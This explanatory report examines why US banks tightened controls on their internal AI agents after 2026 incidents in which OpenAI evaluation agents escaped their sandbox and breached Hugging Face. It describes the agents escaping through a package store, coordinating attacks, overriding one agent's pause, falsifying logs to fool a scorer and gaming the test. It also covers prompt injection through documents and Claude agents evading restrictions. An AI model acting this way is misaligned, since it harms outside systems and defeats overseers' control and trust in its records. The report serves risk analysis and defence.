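# Why US banks began treating their own AI agents as insider risks after the 2026 lab escapes

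## What AI agents do in US banks and who manages their risks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Large US banks now run internal agents, meaning agents that work for the bank on its own systems. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment, a computer system with no intended route to live ones, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not affect the financial industry directly, but Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, treated it as a warning to banks deploying agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) named financial firms among those at greater risk if defenders ignored it. By mid-October, several of the biggest US banks were refusing to let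 customers' own AI assistants move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). On 23 November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cited banking and industry sources who said several large and mid-sized banks were tightening controls on internal agents in reaction to the OpenAI incidents. Among other steps, the banks were bringing agents into their existing programmes for managing identities and access. In effect, they had begun to treat their own software as an insider risk, which is the risk of harm from someone or something that already has legitimate access.

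### From answering to acting

A loan officer who wants help preparing a decision on a small-business loan can ask a chatbot to explain what a healthy debt ratio looks like or to summarise a pasted document. The chatbot returns text, and the officer decides what to do with it.

An agent works in a loop. The bank's software gives the model the instruction together with a list of tools it may use: one opens documents, another queries the customer database, another writes to the loan system. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The surrounding software carries out that request and feeds the result back, and the model produces its next request. For the loan, the loop might run like this:

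1. The agent reads the loan file: the application form, tax returns, bank statements.
2. It queries the database for the applicant's existing loans and repayment history. If the tax return mentions a second company, the model may look that up too, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.
3. It drafts a decision with reasons, perhaps approval for a smaller sum.
4. It writes the draft and a new status to the loan record, where other employees and other programs pick them up.

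Conventional software can do all of this except improvise. A programmer sets the path in advance (if debt exceeds a set share of income, refer to an underwriter), and the same input follows the same path every time. Banks also use robotic process automation, which repeats fixed sequences for high-volume tasks. In an August 2025 guide for banks, the consultancy Deloitte said agents differ because they can plan, make trade-offs and adapt as they go. But according to one remark in Global Finance's *AI In Finance*, only "a fine line" separates a simple agent or process automation from truly agentic systems.

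A bank can also divide the work among several agents. IDC (2026), the market-research firm, outlined a credit approval in which one agent checks the application against set criteria, another estimates how much the bank can lend without collateral, and a supervising agent acts as approver. In Deloitte's example, an investigation into possible money laundering, one agent reads the alert, another reviews the customer's transactions, and a third writes up the findings. A person, rather than an agent, then validates the report before another agent files it with the authorities.

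Much depends on when that human reviews the agent's work. If the loan officer reviews the draft before anything reaches the record, the agent has only made a suggestion, but if the review comes afterwards, the agent has already changed something that others rely on. Grasshopper, a small digital bank, says its agents may help draft loan memos but allows no fully autonomous credit decisions, according to the trade publication Tearsheet. Banks seem less strict about lower-stakes writing. ProSight's *What Agentic AI Means for Banks* mentions customer-service handoffs in which AI takes notes live and adds them straight to the customer's record.

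### What the banks run

BNY, the custody bank long known as Bank of New York Mellon, has been the most open about its agents, which it describes as staff. In February 2026 it had 134 "digital employees" alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). They have logins, email addresses and human managers, and there were only 70 of them less than a year earlier, as Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* noted. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said on a podcast that one of them, Payment Pete, has daily tasks and a manager responsible for training it and checking its work in something like a performance review, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic AI* (2026).

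The agents' jobs are narrower than their job titles suggest. In mid-2025 BNY had two types of agent, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. One looked for weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to patch them and asked a manager for approval. The other validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company-wide information.

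More bank employees probably use agents for software development than for any other work. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report in *Agentic AI's generation gap* that Bank of America had 18,000 developers using coding agents by late 2025. Goldman Sachs has given its engineers an autonomous coding agent called Devin. It has also worked with engineers from the AI company Anthropic on back-office agents to account for trades and vet new clients. Those agents were still in development in February 2026. In May, Anthropic released its own agents for financial work, including credit memos, customer screening and statement audits, as InvestmentNews reported in July in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

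In wealth management, agents work more closely with customers. In July 2026, Morgan Stanley was preparing agents to send financial advisers reminders and recommendations about their clients. Later that summer, it planned to start testing assistants that talk to clients directly. Koren Maranca, the bank's head of AI for wealth management, told Reuters that humans would always oversee the agents, which would not make portfolio decisions. Citi was also preparing to introduce a virtual "team member". Agents at the Swiss bank UBS can do more, placing the trade and completing the money transfer once an adviser and a client have agreed on a transaction.

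JPMorgan Chase has talked most about how long its agents can run. Its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said in June that the bank would have agents in 2026 that run for "an hour or two" rather than two or three minutes, according to Quartz (2026). He expects them to run for days and eventually weeks. An employee can easily check the result when a two-minute run ends, but an agent working for two hours across several programs may take a great many steps before anyone looks.

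It is unclear how much of this deserves to be called agentic. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised readers of the trade publication Risk.net to be skeptical of banks' claims of AI adoption, since there is no clear definition and no settled way to measure the return. The available counts support some of that skepticism. Most come from Evident, a firm that tracks the AI uses that 50 large banks around the world announce in public. Its founders, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), wrote in *How to unchain your agent* that nearly 10% of the uses those banks had announced by March 2026 were agentic. Almost three quarters of those agents were internal, and fewer than half were in full production.

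The trend since then is unclear. Agents made up a record 31% of newly announced uses in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026). In the second quarter their share fell by nearly half, and *Agentic slowdown*, by Mousavizadeh and Ayles, says the banks' agents "largely stayed in the lab". Part of the drop in share came from growth in other kinds of AI tool, as Evident's second-quarter edition counted 93 new uses in total, up 45%. But these figures suggest that the number of new agents fell too, from roughly 20 to perhaps 15. Six banks announced their first agent that quarter, so agents were reaching more banks but not taking on more ambitious work.

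Evident (2026) tracks "agentflation" at US banks, which is the percentage of 15 banks' earnings calls that discuss agentic AI minus the percentage of their announced AI uses that are agentic. The gap almost doubled in the year to July 2026. The measure is rough because it subtracts percentages of two different things, and the latest figure rested on only eight banks. The gap would also widen if executives simply talked more. Still, it is consistent with a survey by the accounting firm KPMG (2026), in which 51% of banks were still piloting agents and 63% named the readiness of their data and access to it as a challenge in deploying them.

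These sources don't cover agents that banks never announce, and a bank may not issue a press release about a back-office coding assistant. The label also matters less for risk than for marketing, because a simple agent with extensive system access can do more harm than a sophisticated one with little access.

### What an agent needs in order to work

The loan agent needs a model to choose its steps, tools to carry them out, and credentials and permissions to use the bank's systems. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a computer system which account is making a request. Permissions determine what that account may read, change or delete.

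Suppose that whoever set up the loan agent gave its account access to every customer's file because that was quicker than granting access one application at a time. A mistaken query could then pull up the finances of people unrelated to the application. If the account can also edit existing records, the agent can misread an instruction and overwrite a repayment history. A chatbot that made the same mistakes would only produce a bad answer. In Deloitte's later work on the risks, Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues listed unauthorised data access, unintended changes to documents and endless loops among the results of badly set permissions. They also pointed out that small errors compound when an agent acts on them quickly and often. In one of their examples, an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, and the agents that look for money laundering then inherit its mistakes.

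Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the loan file. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's commands from the outside data they process, as American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* explains for one popular agent. In an attack that security specialists call prompt injection, an applicant could hide an instruction in a PDF, and an agent that opens the file might carry out the instruction using the bank's credentials.

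Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argued that an agent can create weaknesses by taking an unexpected step toward the goal its bank assigned, and that these weaknesses may be hard to spot in real time and may compound as the agent keeps working. In the loan case, the agent might copy files to a shared folder because it can process them faster there. The loan decisions would be fine, but the tax returns would be stored in the wrong place.

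Most of these bank examples are hypothetical. The real cases that Mousavizadeh and Ayles gathered in March came from other industries. At the consultancy McKinsey, a security firm's attacking agent used a flaw in an internal AI platform to gain full read and write access to a live database. At Meta, an agent told to tidy a researcher's inbox took the instruction too literally and nearly emptied the inbox. Mousavizadeh and Ayles argued that the access and autonomy that make agents useful also make them hard to control, so a bank cannot remove the danger without making its agents less useful.

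### Who looks after the risk

Banks were already dividing responsibility for risk among what they call the "three lines of defence" long before they had agents. The first line is the business that takes the risk, here the lending department, which wants the agent, benefits from it and answers for what the agent does. The second is risk management and compliance, which set limits and challenge the business from outside its chain of command. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim and reports to the board.

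Specialist teams work within this structure, though their place in it varies by bank. Each would ask different questions about the loan agent.

| Team | What it normally looks after | What it might ask about the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Networks, accounts and defence against intruders; often issues credentials too | What can this login reach? Could a doctored document steer the agent? |
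| Insider risk | Employees and contractors who misuse or mishandle access they legitimately hold | Why did this account open files unrelated to its task? |
| Model risk | Testing, approving and monitoring the models the bank relies on | Are the draft decisions accurate, and do they stay accurate? |
| Compliance | Laws and rules, such as those on fair lending and privacy | Can the bank explain a refusal to the applicant? |

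The copied tax returns show how each of these teams can miss the same problem. The login is valid, so an alarm built to catch intruders may not go off. The model-risk team tested the quality of the decisions, which are good. Insider-risk staff look for odd behaviour by trusted accounts, but they judge what is odd by how people behave. Opening 4,000 files overnight would be unusual for an employee but could be normal for an agent.

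Some banks have tried to coordinate the teams that oversee AI. BMO, a Canadian bank with a large US business, published principles in March 2026 under which its data, risk and audit teams and a dedicated "Responsible AI" group check each use of AI at every stage of its life. Goss and colleagues proposed naming an owner, a validator and a steward for agents, with risk, compliance and cybersecurity teams governing them jointly. This is a consultancy's recommendation and offers little evidence of how many banks have people in those roles. Staffing may be harder than coordination. In KPMG's survey, 41% of banks named a shortage of human oversight skills as a challenge in deploying agents. One bank executive told Evident in late 2025 that the risk team was already busy stopping employees from accidentally letting AI too close to sensitive data or clients' money, according to a summary in Finadium's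 *Evident*.

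## How OpenAI's agents left their test environment and reached Hugging Face

OpenAI did not connect its agents with an intrusion that Hugging Face had shut down until 20 July 2026, a week after the shutdown, even though it had security staff on call and a test environment built to contain the agents. The fullest accounts come from the two companies and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also worked on the investigation.

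### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, on 21 July, that it ran the exercises without the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

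About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be unusually persistent. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent worked on its own isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But hacking exercises often require ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let the agents fetch them from Artifactory, a program that stores copies of such packages. Many agents could connect to this package store, which OpenAI hosted itself and which had internet access.

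Many of the exercises had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the target programs through the intended flaw, according to METR. OpenAI said in its 26 August technical report that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to keep working for days.

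### The first breakouts

The trouble began in training on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the online files it needed. It tried to get out through the package store and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using what others had posted.

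In late June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. They used it so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI's responders found the break-in the next day, took the store offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

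### From the package store to Hugging Face

The repair held for about a day. On 8 July, agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. Late that evening, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application running on the servers of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. OpenAI counted 14 that allowed uploads to the platform.

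Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. The weakness exposed some of the company's credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By OpenAI's final count, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

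The agents took little customer data, considering how far they got. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all seemingly related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. One agent did alter a private code repository and propose a change under a misleadingly innocent description, but nobody merged it.

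The attack had already lost most of its momentum when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents had stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that something outside the agents shut them down.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole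 attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. The alert did not concern Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI to the answer. Agents had taken control of the machine running their test environment and moved into connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. They then took control of a research cluster and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. They also opened connections that could have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

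On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. That day the responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board. OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July.

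The companies' own accounts show at least five occasions on which somebody noticed something:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents probing the research network and exchanging messages through the package store | The responders advised that the run did not need to stop |
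| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents with administrator control of the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing two days later |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its servers | Hugging Face shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual account activity in research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection on 20 July |

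OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to identify its own agents. That is roughly consistent with the delay of about a week that Reuters reported from unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. But counting from the first command makes OpenAI's record look better than it was. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, its responders had correctly worked out that agents in an evaluation were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network, but they let the run continue. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

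### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its first statement. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise from public information. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that a scorer would check their transcripts, the logs of their actions, and reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they organised a research effort to fool the scorer they expected, and some of them went looking on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that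 might reveal how the scorer worked.

METR had better evidence about the agents' motives than Hugging Face, which could see their actions but not their reasoning. OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

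In its August account, OpenAI takes a position somewhere in between. It still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, but agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. Both explanations amount to cheating on a test, but METR's is more troubling for anyone who hopes to control an agent by limiting its task. These agents had a narrow assignment and the means to complete it, yet they kept going because they guessed wrong about how OpenAI would grade them.

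The agents also recognized that they were out of bounds. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though someone in charge had approved the attack. A few agents refused to take part, including one that wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" after reading what the others were doing.

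Some agents also falsified their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the agent ran a different command from the one shown in the log. All of these were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

The figure of 1,200 agents seems solid because a simple text search of OpenAI's logs found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. The findings on who attacked, and why, are less certain. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. OpenAI also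 chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

### Which safeguards failed

The test environment's isolation was the first safeguard to fail. OpenAI had blocked direct routes to the internet but left an indirect one through the package store, so the isolation depended on the store's security. OpenAI's engineers had tested the environment, but the agents had days to work on the store and got out by combining flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

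The separation between agents was even weaker. OpenAI ran each agent on its own virtual computer, but the agents shared a package store that was not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write to the store, so they could set up the first message board without breaking anything. Once the agents could communicate, a discovery by one was available to hundreds.

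Poor credential security helped the agents at nearly every stage. A shared credential at OpenAI helped agents gain administrator rights in June. Hugging Face users had accidentally published their own keys, and the company's data-processing servers held credentials that gave access to other parts of the company. On 19 July, agents got back into OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. Some of the accounts involved were legitimate, which makes the episode look less like a conventional break-in and more like the insider problem that banks later saw in it.

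OpenAI's most avoidable failure was in detection. It already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably flattering, because the company improved the monitors with the incident in mind. An alert is also of limited use if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did in June.

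OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are much safer than the test setup. When it repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own tests, and it described similar results for its coding product as preliminary. The argument still has some force, because a company that buys a commercial agent does not normally ask it to hack things with the filters off. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will misbehave.

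### Other companies

Hugging Face's timeline also mentioned a third-party provider without naming it, and on 28 July Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters identified it as Modal Labs. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. A customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that service belonged to the project behind ExploitGym, which helps explain why the agents looked there.

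OpenAI has also acknowledged that agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. In two of the four cases, the agents only read data. OpenAI's technical report refers to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1."

By the end of July, Anthropic had also reported cases in which its agents got out of test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

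Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

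### What remains disputed or unknown

Outside sources now corroborate much of OpenAI's description of its powerful models. Hugging Face described an autonomous attacker five days before OpenAI admitted any involvement, and METR read the agents' messages itself. Some security specialists had initially suspected hype, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's description as marketing until someone else corroborated it.

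The events of 19 July and the breakouts in May fell outside the dates that METR could investigate, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what agents did inside OpenAI. METR did not check the company's technical report, and it could not run the research model that caused most of the damage because OpenAI had blocked access to it. It is therefore unclear whether those agents would have done something worse under other conditions or, beyond OpenAI's own analysis, how their training produced this behaviour.

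The legal consequences are also unsettled. The security expert Schneier asked in August why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state still has to prove this. OpenAI has attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and its agents did rely on previously unknown flaws. But the company's own chronology may weaken that defence, since its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and probe its network in June.

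## What bank sources told Reuters, and how much the lab incidents explain

Nobody has reported an attack on a bank like the one on Hugging Face. The evidence that the July attack changed how banks run their own agents comes almost entirely from one Reuters story, published on 23 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters identified its informants only as banking and industry sources, but for most claims it said how many sources it had. The table below lists those claims, along with some from two retellings of the story, The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) and, in Mexico, Tribuna's *Bancos estadounidenses crean ‘interruptores de emergencia’ para frenar agentes de IA* (2026).

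| What Reuters reported about the banks | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| They are limiting what internal agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| They are working on ways to notice an agent using an employee's credentials, and on kill switches, which stop an agent and cut it off from other systems | Four, according to Tribuna |
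| They are bringing agents into identity and access management, the programme through which a bank grants, reviews and withdraws permissions | Two |
| They are restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities, and isolating test environments from day-to-day systems | Two |
| They are limiting how long agents can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and making backup plans | One |
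| They are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One, according to The News International |
| They have become warier of adopting the newest AI models | One |
| They are treating agents more like employees | No number given |
| Several of them set up internal teams to examine their systems | No number given |
| They are scrutinising internal agents in reaction to the OpenAI escapes | No number given |

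The two people who talked about credentials may be among the four who talked about access, so the whole story could have as few as four sources.

Reuters made its most important claim in its own voice, writing that the scrutiny of internal agents "is a reaction to" the escapes at OpenAI, and did not say how many sources supported it. Only one source clearly drew the causal link, saying that the Hugging Face incident had put banks off the latest models and prompted tighter limits on agents. Reuters attributed a sentence that opens "To avoid incidents such as those at Hugging Face" to four sources, but readers can't tell whether that phrase is the sources' explanation or the reporter's.

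### Whose words these are

The News International quotes only one person by name, Naresh Raheja, a former official at a federal bank regulator, who talked about monitoring agents after deployment. The rest of the story is paraphrase, including the comparison of agents with employees. Tribuna attributes that comparison to people familiar with the matter and adds that banks audit which systems an agent consults, what it does there and whether a human approved.

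"Insider risk" is a fair description of the change, although nobody quoted in this coverage uses the word "insider". The phrase was already in use. In June, ai4fis' *Treat an agent like an inside threat* (2026), a newsletter for financial firms, covered a Google DeepMind playbook for monitoring a capable agent the way a security team monitors a privileged insider. The comparison to employees goes back at least to August 2025, when American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* discussed access rights for agents alongside the rule that employees get the data and systems they need "and no more".

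The two retellings differ on how far the banks have gone. Tribuna says they are implementing kill switches, while The News International says they are "reviewing" the switches and "studying" how to spot an agent on a human's login. The second version, in which the banks have done much less, is probably closer to the original, because The News International follows Reuters' sentences almost word for word elsewhere.

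### What anonymous sources can and cannot show

Reuters knows who its unnamed sources are, and four of them gave similar accounts, so the story is unlikely to be the result of one person exaggerating. It is reasonable to accept that more than one US bank has been tightening access for its own agents.

The sourcing supports little beyond that. The four sources might work at four banks, one, or none, since "industry sources" could include consultants and security software vendors. "Several" banks could mean three or fifteen. The sources gave no dates for the changes, so readers can't tell whether a bank adopted a control in May or October. Both retellings rely on Reuters, so they don't independently confirm its report.

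The sources may also have had their own reasons for describing the changes as they did. A bank that expects questions from its regulator benefits from a story about banks being careful. A security manager who has wanted stricter permissions for two years may get the budget more easily by mentioning Hugging Face, and may later sincerely remember it as the reason for the change. The accounts may still be true, but these possibilities are a reason to trust them more on what banks are doing than on why.

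### The internal review teams

The best evidence for a link to the escapes is that some banks had teams study them. According to The News International, several large and mid-sized banks set up internal teams that studied how the models got past their restrictions, checked whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses and recommended further protections.

By the end of August, OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had all published detailed accounts that the teams could read. None of the teams appears to have published anything itself, so how the comparison went is unknown. The package store through which OpenAI's agents escaped would be an obvious place to start. A bank that uses coding agents probably has a similar store, since its programmers also need outside software. A review team could check whether agents can write to that store, whether they share a login for it, and whether it can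 connect to the internet.

A team could also compare its people and procedures with OpenAI's, whose responders let the tests continue after a warning in June. A bank might ask who would receive a similar warning at 2 a.m., and whether that person has the authority to stop an agent halfway through the night's fraud checks.

It is less clear what the teams recommended. Some of the new limits in Reuters' story presumably came from them, but nothing in the coverage links a particular limit to a particular team. Some of the access controls existed before the escapes, and banks then "tested, reinforced or extended them as needed", according to The News International. That could mean anything from rebuilding part of a network to confirming that an old rule still worked. It is also unclear whether any team found a weakness like OpenAI's. The story reports that no bank was affected, but a bank could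 have been vulnerable without being affected.

### What happened when

If the escapes caused the tightening, it should have come after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed them. These are the main public events between June and November 2026 that could have influenced how banks control agents:

- 10 June: Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, covered a study by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software.
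- 12–13 June: Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) described supervisors pressing banks on data access and governance.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
- 23 July: Crosman presented the attack as a warning to banks. On the same day two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the dates in Indusface's *An AI kill switch is only half the control*.
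- 3 August: Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, reported that Anthropic's agents had broken out of test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems.
- 10 September: Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI had overhauled its response system.
- 14 September: Crosman (2026), in *11 ways banks can counter the threat of AI agent swarms*, offered banks advice after analyses found that agents could launch attacks unprompted.
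- Mid-October: Citi and Bank of America became the latest banks to restrict customers' AI agents.
- 22 October: Axios reported that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts.
- 28 October: Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, suggested digital identities and better agent management as an answer to rogue agents.
- Early November: the OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating generative and agentic AI.
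- 23 November: Reuters reported the tightening of internal controls.

The order of events is compatible with Reuters' explanation, but no entry in the list gives a date when a bank changed a control on its own agents. Reuters' story establishes only that banks were tightening controls by late November. By then they had heard about the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes, customers' agents and a new examination framework, and any of these could have prompted the changes.

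### How much the escapes explain

The content of the controls is better evidence than their timing, because several controls match particular failures at OpenAI quite closely. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs, and banks are reportedly keeping activity records where agents cannot alter them. Agents got back into OpenAI's systems with keys that earlier agents had left behind, and banks want kill switches that also identify any processes an agent created. Some of OpenAI's agents had budgets that let them work for days, and banks are limiting how long agents run. A bank worried only about inaccurate loan decisions would probably not choose these measures.

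The match is not conclusive. Security staff were isolating test systems and protecting logs long before AI agents existed, so a competent team might have written much the same list without reading about Hugging Face.

Some of the tightening began before the lab escapes. Reuters wrote that banks had "already" been cracking down on how their own agents function, and PYMNTS described BNY's limits on its agents' access in mid-2025, a year before the escapes. Backup plans were not new either. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* described continuity plans with manual reviews and rerouting rules, but expressed doubt that they would work as well in practice as on paper.

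Scrutiny by bank supervisors is the strongest rival explanation. Supervisors were asking about guardrails, data access, human oversight and kill switches in June, according to Reuters' story in The Daily Record (2026), before the public had heard of any escape. By mid-October, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) was describing US and European regulators as interested in whether banks could recover from serious disruptions. The OCC's framework then included control, resilience and proof that controls work among its six main headings. On 18 November, PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported a legal analysis that treated the framework as a way for banks to check whether their existing controls work. A bank could have an internal team do that checking to prepare for an examiner just as easily as to learn from the Hugging Face incident.

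Pressure from supervisors can explain the kill switches, data limits and backup plans even without the OpenAI incidents. It explains less well why bank teams studied how the models got past their restrictions. The two explanations also overlap after July, because regulators read the same news as bankers. A bank that tightened its controls in November to satisfy an examiner may have been responding indirectly to the escapes.

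Customers' agents are a weaker explanation. The banks' stated reasons for keeping them out in October concerned liability and deposits more than sandboxes. *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, described banks telling regulators that such agents might move idle cash to earn higher interest. Preventing that doesn't require a bank to shorten its own loan agent's working hours. The concerns overlap somewhat, since JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, justified the bank's limits partly by the danger of thousands of agents running out of control. But he said this three months after OpenAI's disclosure, so the escapes may have influenced him.

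Banks had also heard earlier warnings about AI. In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, the US Treasury hosted a meeting with the chief executives of several of the largest banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos and similar models, RTÉ reported. Officials wanted the banks to defend their systems, which is a different problem from restraining their own software.

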